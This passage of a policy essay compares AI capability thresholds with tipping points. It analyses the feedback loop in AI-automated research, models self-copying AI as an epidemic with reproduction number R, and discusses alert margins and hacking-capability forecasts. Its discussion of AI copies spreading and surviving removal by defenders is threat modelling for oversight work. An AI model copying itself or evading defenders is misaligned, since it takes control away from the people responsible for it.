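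Cunningham's team uses the middle row. In 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that full automation of AI research could set off runaway progress in software alone. The lower rows of the table would support their argument, but the upper rows would not. Effort may also be growing faster now than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress had not sped up to match, r would be lower.

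### Partial automation

AI does only part of the research today, so doubling the software level less than doubles the research effort. The loop gain is r multiplied by the number of times effort doubles when software doubles, and the loop sustains itself only if this gain is above 1. The gain equals r under full automation, because effort then doubles once each time software doubles, and is smaller than r under partial automation.

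Cunningham's team estimates the product using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which they calculate that a doubling of software efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those points must also double research effort for growth to sustain itself, which requires about 15 per cent more effort per point. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. They were using a model far more capable than the one released in February 2025, when the benefit was doubtful. Spread over the 16 points between the February 2025 model and Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop gain of roughly 0.56.

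The team thinks the survey figure is very likely too high. It points out that a researcher's productivity can rise more than total research effort, because research also needs computing power. Both considerations suggest a lower loop gain. But an average over 16 points can be well below the gain over the last few. If staff were 1.5 times as productive after the first 11 points and four times as productive after the last five, each of those five points would have added about 22 per cent to productivity. The loop would then already have been sustaining itself, at least for a while. The result also depends heavily on r. Replacing r = 1 with the 2.1 in the last row of the table raises the loop gain from 0.56 to about 1.2.

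The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham's figures imply it would have to be a little under twice as strong. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, since each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

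Bottlenecks could weaken the loop even if it does pass 1. Suppose training a model needs two processes that each use one unit of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 1.01. Total efficiency never quite doubles, so progress speeds up briefly and then stalls. Testing ideas also requires chips, and AI can generate ideas faster than anyone can test them. Better methods may have their full effect only in larger training runs, as the first two rows of the table suggest. In that case, software progress would slow whenever computing power stopped growing.

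More capable AI brings in revenue that can buy more chips and data, which could strengthen the loop. Cunningham's team includes this effect in the condition for self-sustaining growth but leaves it out of the estimate, partly because the economic loop is slower.

### What a doubled pace reveals about the loop

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, which is a different variable from the loop gain. The equations of Cunningham's team connect the two. If staff and chips grow steadily and the loop gain, g, stays constant, the pace of software progress, v, changes as

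dv/dt = v × [a − b(1 − g)v]

Here a reflects how fast staff and chips grow, b reflects how fast ideas run out, and g is the loop gain. The pace of software progress settles at a ÷ [b(1 − g)], which is 1/(1 − g) times what it would be without feedback. A loop gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace and a gain of 0.8 makes it five times as fast, but neither leads to a runaway.

Overall AI progress also depends on the size of training runs, so doubling its pace requires software progress to speed up more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts this speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times. In the equation, this corresponds to a loop gain of 0.6 to 0.67. OpenAI's fivefold limit would correspond to a gain of about 0.9 if software and computation previously contributed equally to progress. On this reading, both companies' cutoffs fall below the dynamical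 threshold, and Anthropic's leaves the larger margin.

That ordering holds only if the loop gain rises slowly. If a new model pushed the gain from 0.3 to 1.2 within weeks, the pace of progress would take longer to rise, and the company would pass the dynamical threshold before its progress had doubled. A one-off improvement in tools could also double the pace for a time while the loop gain stayed low. According to Cotra, such a boost fades because faster research uses up easy ideas faster, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Anthropic's policy requires that AI plausibly caused the speed-up, which rules out a doubling from extra chips but not a temporary one from AI.

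Fluctuations in the pace would not give an early warning either. In the equation, a temporary boost fades at the rate a, whatever the loop gain g is. Recovery therefore does not slow as g approaches 1, so even a perfect record of the pace would show it climbing but would show no critical slowing down. Epoch AI has looked for a runaway in the trend itself by fitting straight lines and hyperbolas, which rise towards infinity at a finite date, to four measures of ability and comparing how well each predicted data not used in the fit. A growth process with a loop gain above 1 would follow something like a hyperbola, but Epoch AI traced the acceleration to reasoning models.

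### Who measures the loop

METR, an outside group where Cotra works, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its results on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

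The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an Argentine news report. Cunningham's team had warned that AI could become much better at the narrow tasks that speed up AI research, such as making code run faster, while improving at its old rate in work that computers can't easily check. METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

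The loop gain is much harder to obtain. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but said it had little confidence in this because its view had changed several times during the study. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. By the figures of Cunningham's team, a true doubling of research effort would sustain the loop at r = 1 only if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of the earlier one. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff gave quick guesses and one person's speed-up does not translate directly into a company's.

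Before METR published the report, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also lets the company keep private the numbers that would show how close the loop gain is to 1. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of large acceleration before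 full automation.

Cunningham's team says developers would have to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to discoveries. The team found no public data on spending to run AI for research. The best evidence on how model ability raises research effort would come from a trial that randomly gave teams models of different strength. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity, want governments to make developers report the automated share of research, the pace of progress and the division of research spending. Those figures would cover much of what Cunningham's team wants published.

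This case most resembles the planetary boundary for climate, whose threshold scientists know only as a range. Here, the uncertainty in r alone gives a range that extends both below and above where AI stood in September 2026, so a developer that tried to stop at the cautious end would already have passed it. A doubling of the pace is easier to measure, but whether it comes before or after the threshold depends on the same missing data.

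### Copies that make copies

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The same number could describe AI systems that copy themselves onto other computers. If each copy makes R further copies on average, one copy leads to R in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

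1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

This is the formula for how much feedback multiplies the pace of research, with R in place of the loop gain. The table adds two other quantities. The spread is a standard deviation, and it assumes that the number of further copies each copy produces follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events.

| R | Expected total | Spread around it | Generations until a large outbreak shrinks to 1 per cent |
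|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 458 |

When R is above 1, growth can continue until something outside the process stops it, but it may not start at once. At R = 1.1, the line of copies from a single original still dies out about 82 per cent of the time, so several lines could fail before one took off. *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* studies this delay for diseases and suggests that forecasters should predict both when R will pass 1 and how long after that a major outbreak will take to arrive.

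R also depends on how quickly defenders find and remove the copies. Suppose each copy makes one working copy of itself every ten days. If defenders remove each copy after five days on average, R is 0.5, but if they need 20 days, R is 2. The model is the same in both cases, so testing the model alone cannot show whether R is above or below 1.

### Early warning in epidemics

The last column of the table shows why epidemiologists expect a genuine warning sign before R reaches 1. Outbreaks die away more slowly as R approaches 1, and their rate of decay falls to zero there. This is called critical slowing down, and no health authority chose the point at which it happens. If a disease would spread from one person to ten others when nobody is immune, R is 0.5 with 95 per cent of people immune, 0.9 with 91 per cent and 1 with 90 per cent. As vaccination declines, cases brought in from abroad cause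 longer and more variable clusters, which a health agency could notice before any epidemic began.

This often works in simulations. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) found good support for its methods across several kinds of model. However, predicting the arrival of a disease is harder than predicting its disappearance. According to *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*, O'Regan and Drake found this in 2013 in simple epidemic models with infected people arriving from outside, although variance was still the best predictor. The difference makes some sense, because there are many cases to observe when a disease is dying out and few before it arrives.

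Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* that few studies had documented critical slowing down in observed disease data. Drake and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The statistics of epidemic transitions* that existing methods for following epidemics are of little use before sustained transmission begins.

COVID-19 was a large-scale test of early warning signals. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports that in European countries the usual indicators mostly fell before the second wave, when theory predicted they would rise. Infections were still declining from the first wave when contacts increased again, and the slow decline hid the signal. Conditions had changed too quickly for the theory to apply.

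The same would probably be true of self-copying AI. Vaccination rates drift over years, but a developer can release a much better model in a day, and R could go from 0.5 to 2 without spending any time near 1. Watching for longer and more variable chains would also require small outbreaks of self-copying AI, and most people would want to prevent the first one.

### Tests of the skills behind self-copying

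AISI has measured parts of the ability instead. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, 20 groups of tests covering skills such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups, and in nine on the hardest versions. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-copying tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but that such attempts would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests were simplified and controlled, and they did not include models from 2026.

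Scores like these don't translate into a value of R. Suppose that making a working copy takes four skills and a model succeeds at each 60 per cent of the time. It then makes a copy in about 13 per cent of attempts. If defenders stop it after one attempt, R is about 0.13, and if it gets eight attempts, R is just over 1. Estimating R would require measuring how many attempts a copy gets on ordinary networks and how long it survives there. AISI's tests measure neither, and an exercise against active defenders would be a safer way to do so than a real outbreak.

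OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables of capability thresholds don't include self-copying. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists it as a risk the company is studying but sets no High or Critical level for it. A limit on component skills would come before R = 1 for networks with quick defenders and possibly after it for networks with slow ones.

The closest parallel among the planetary boundaries is ocean acidification, where the boundary is set well short of an exact threshold at 1, partly because polar water reaches that threshold first. Similarly, R would pass 1 first on badly defended networks. A regulator could likewise set a limit of 0.5, where one escaped copy leads to an expected total of two copies, or 0.9, where it leads to ten. The mathematics fixes the threshold at 1, but the regulator would still have to decide how large an outbreak is acceptable.

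## What kind of warning a chosen cutoff allows

Disease outbreaks can lengthen before an epidemic. Most AI capability thresholds have no similar warning sign, so developers test a model to find out how close it is to a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its central tests "early warning evaluations". These work differently from the "early warning signals" that ecologists use, despite the similar name.

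### Tests, alerts and what they measure

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. The alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff, with outside experts if necessary, work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

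The company assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside Google. It checks later versions for large gains after post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. It may also test more often or move the alert if progress becomes too fast for the existing safety margin.

Other companies have similar schedules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published policies specified when or how often to test, typically before release, during training and after release. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have a risk tier that their present model has not reached, so they always have another limit to watch. METR's template for such policies (2025) includes a heading for estimates of when models will reach higher tiers.

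All of these tools measure level or trend. A test score is a level, and an estimated date for the next tier extends a trend. An alert threshold is a second, lower cutoff on the same scale, and it changes only when staff change it. Under Google's framework, staff may change it when a model turns out to be far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable.

### How far below the cutoff the alert must sit

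An alert is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. The gap depends on how fast ability grows, how often developers test, how long safeguards take to install and how much the testers miss. If ability grows steadily, the cutoff should be higher than the alert by a factor of

2^((T + L) ÷ D) × m

Here T is the time between tests, L is the time needed for safeguards, D is the time ability takes to double, and m is the factor by which testers underestimate the model.

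Suppose ability is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the cutoff is 40 hours. Suppose also that ability doubles every four months, tests come every two months, safeguards take one month to put in place, and tests underestimate ability by a factor of 1.5. Ability could then grow by a factor of 2^(3/4) in the three months needed for the next test and the safeguards. The alert must therefore be lower than the cutoff by a factor of 2^(3/4) × 1.5, or about 2.5, which puts it at about 16 hours.

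In the worst case, a model scores just under 16 hours, so nobody acts, but its true ability is nearly 24 hours. Two months later its score is 22 hours, which triggers the alert, but its true ability is 34. The safeguards are ready a month after that, just as its true ability reaches 40 hours.

| Time for ability to double | Growth in three months | Required factor | Alert for a 40-hour cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
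| 8 months | 1.30 | 1.9 | 20.6 hours |
| 4.7 months | 1.56 | 2.3 | 17.1 hours |
| 4 months | 1.68 | 2.5 | 15.9 hours |
| 2 months | 2.83 | 4.2 | 9.4 hours |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor that the margin has to cover, so a margin that was large enough can become too small. If a developer set the alert for an eight-month doubling time and ability doubled every four months instead, the model could reach 52 hours and spend six weeks over the cutoff before its safeguards were ready.

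A wide margin also has disadvantages. If the testers in the main example missed nothing, the safeguards would be ready at least two months before the model needed them. If ability also doubled only every eight months, they would be ready more than seven months early. In the meantime, users would lose access to useful abilities and the company would lose money. How much of these losses to accept in return for protection is a value judgement, like the choice of cutoff.

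Developers can also shrink the margin by testing monthly and preparing safeguards in advance, which lowers the required factor from 2.5 to about 1.8.

Older policies measured the gap between tests in effective compute, which combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the training method. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy before 2026 included a preliminary assessment, followed by a fuller one if a model was at least four times ahead in effective compute on relevant tests, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

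If tests are scheduled by growth in effective compute, they come more often as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so it would take about 7.6 months to grow fourfold and 9.8 months to grow sixfold. If progress were twice as fast, both times would halve and tests would come twice as often. The margin would have to grow only to cover the time needed for safeguards. But effective compute may not track the dangerous ability, which could also improve through fine-tuning or better software around the model.

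The factor that testers miss may matter more than the schedule. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks with two token budgets. With two million tokens, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it had an even chance on tasks that take 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If testers used the small budget and attackers the large one, m would be 3.4 and the alert would have to be set at about 7 hours. That is a bigger change than halving the doubling time would cause.

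Google tries to test a model with the software and computing power that real systems built on it are likely to have, and accepts that others may work harder than its testers to draw out the model's abilities. The exception is AI research, where Google does not expect anyone else to put in much more effort than it does. For AI research, it may also use records of its own progress.

The formula also assumes smooth growth. If a new model brings six months' progress at once, one test result could fall below the alert and the next above the cutoff. The margin would then have to cover the largest jump likely between two tested versions. AISI's Zero Energy range gave no warning that a model was getting close, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra always did. The earlier 32-step range gave some warning, because models completed part of it before any finished it.

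### The record of the forecasts

The margin depends on a forecast of how fast ability will grow, and AISI's work on hacking suggests that such forecasts can go out of date within months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated that figure in December. In February 2026 AISI lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. By May two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends.

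Anyone who sets a margin has to treat a trend as a prediction, although AISI had warned that its fitted curve was "not a future prediction". If a cutoff lies three doublings above today's best model, the first estimate puts it 24 months away and the revised estimate 14. If it lies one doubling away, the estimates differ by just over three months. Trend forecasts are therefore safer for placing an alert just below a cutoff than for planning years ahead.

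The February estimate looked robust, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. That check tests how much the estimate depends on each past model, but gives little idea of whether the next model will follow the same trend.

The estimated doubling time also depends heavily on the trend's starting date. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for hacking ability since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months starts in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A long record gives more data, but it can average a slow period with a fast one.

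AISI's longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how far above the trend it was, or whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A later AISI post reports that the apparent pace of progress also depends on how much computing power testers let a model use.

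In December AISI's forecasts missed again. AISI had expected Zero Energy, a simulated network, to remain unsolved by the year's models, but it "was solved the first time we used it", AISI said, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had kept raising its forecasts all year, and progress still exceeded them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report by CursDeGuvernare. Help Net Security notes that the network was small, with no cloud identity services, no real users and none of the old systems found in most companies.

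These errors all went in the same direction. They are few and not independent, since they come from one fast year. Still, anyone with this record has reason to plan for faster growth than the fitted line shows. In the earlier example, planning for a two-month doubling time would move the alert from 16 hours to about 9. AISI sees no evidence that progress in hacking will slow. If it did slow, the wider margin would bring in safeguards too early.

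### What each mistake costs

People who have learned from lakes and ice sheets to look for slowing recovery might want a similar sign before they restrict an AI model. A chosen cutoff produces no such sign, however close the model gets. The sign is absent whether the model is at 4 hours or at 39, so its absence should not change anyone's estimate of how close the model is. A regulator who took that absence as reassurance would still be reassured after the model had passed the cutoff.

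Treating a cutoff as a cliff also makes everything below it look safe. Under Google's framework, a model that has reached none of the company's levels is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Google's reason is that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning makes sense if danger begins at the level, but less sense if harm rises smoothly.

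In the earlier group of 1,000 would-be attackers, whose skills are spread evenly, a model that gives 3.9 units of help lets 390 succeed, and one that gives 4.1 lets 410 succeed. With a limit at 4, only the second model would need special safeguards, although it helps only 20 more attackers succeed. Google DeepMind (2025) reduces this problem by applying some protections as part of normal development, before a model reaches a critical level.

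People who expect disaster as soon as a model crosses a limit may also dismiss the limit as a false alarm if nothing happens, and ignore the next one. Suppose a type of attack occurs once every ten years on average and a new model doubles the rate. The chance of a year without an attack falls only from 90 to 82 per cent, so a quiet year is very weak evidence that the limit was wrong. People could dismiss planetary boundaries in the same way, since countries have breached seven of the nine without a sudden global collapse.

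Mistaking a tipping point for a movable limit is the most dangerous error, partly because moving the limit can seem harmless at first. In the earlier example, if a regulator raised system C's limit from 4 to 6, the system would lose three points of function. Encouraged by the small loss, the regulator might raise the limit to 8, and the system would permanently lose nearly all its function.

Comparing risks one company at a time can have the same effect. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. It says that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is a reasonable estimate of what one release adds when harm rises smoothly. But if seven companies each add one unit of pressure to system C, the seventh unit tips the system, even though each company can truthfully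 say that its own unit is small.

A company can remove a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can reverse a change that has passed a tipping point. Where a feedback is plausible, as in AI research that speeds up AI research, people should therefore treat a limit as if a tipping point might lie beyond it until they have evidence against one. Treating every limit this way would make people disbelieve the warnings again, so the choice should depend on the evidence for a feedback.

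### The case for lines that are arbitrary

There is a strong argument for a bright line, a limit so clear that everyone can tell when someone has crossed it, even if nothing special happens there. An arbitrary line can let people who do not trust each other act together, as long as they all know where it is. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, for example, but letting each driver choose is far worse. If a cutoff did not help people coordinate, a developer might as well strengthen its safeguards gradually as AI capability grows.

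A cutoff also protects people from their own later reasoning. Suppose a company decides case by case whether to release a model that is 5 per cent more capable than the last. Each time the extra risk looks small and the cost of stopping looks large, so it goes ahead. After 14 releases capability has nearly doubled, although nobody decided that a doubling was acceptable. A cutoff fixed in advance makes the company decide that before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

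The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes related points in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Safeguards against biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks can take a long time to build, so developers need to know in advance when they will need them. Predefined thresholds also let outsiders hold a company to a standard and make its decisions less ad hoc.

But the clearest limits tend to be poor guides to harm. A developer can calculate the computation for a training run before it starts, so it almost always knows in advance whether the run will cross a limit on computation. The Forum considers computation useful at best as a first filter, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A limit on estimated risk would track harm more closely. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because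 they have data on how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no such data. Capability thresholds are a compromise between limits on computation and limits on estimated risk.

Anthropic's first policy drew a bright line by committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company hoped that capability thresholds would become clear coordination points for the whole industry. By 2026 it described a "zone of ambiguity" instead, as reported in AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. A bright line needs an equally clear measurement, and Anthropic says it still can't specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed the line.

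Anthropic's other reason for the change was competition. If one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument against a cutoff that only one company observes, but it also supports having one that all of them observe. Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

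Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that the new policy is built on flexibility. Flexibility lets a company respond to what it learns, but it gives rivals and regulators little to rely on. A company that has rewritten one cutoff will also find it harder to persuade others that it will keep the next one.

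### Graded responses

When harm rises smoothly, it makes sense for safeguards to rise smoothly too. If safeguards cost 12 million dollars and all become necessary at a single cutoff, a company whose model is near it can save the full 12 million by producing a slightly lower score. If they are phased in over four steps of equal cost, a slightly lower score saves only 3 million, so the company has less incentive to understate the result and an honest mistake does less harm.

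In April 2026 Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below its critical levels and cover "significant" risks instead of "severe" ones. It now has them for biological and similar weapons, and for AI research and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The requirements are proportionately lighter. For example, only models at a critical level need a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards.

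Grading can go wrong in the same way as the 5 per cent releases if staff decide at each stage how much more protection is proportionate. Fixing several steps in advance avoids most of this problem, because a company that misses a step has then broken a rule that outsiders can point to.

The warning time limits how close together the steps can be. Suppose each step is twice as high as the one before and the margin is 2.5, as in the main example. The alert for the next step would then sit at 80 per cent of the current one, so a developer would have to start preparing the next set of safeguards before its model reached the current step. If ability doubled every two months, the margin would be 4.2, and the developer would be preparing for the next two steps at once.
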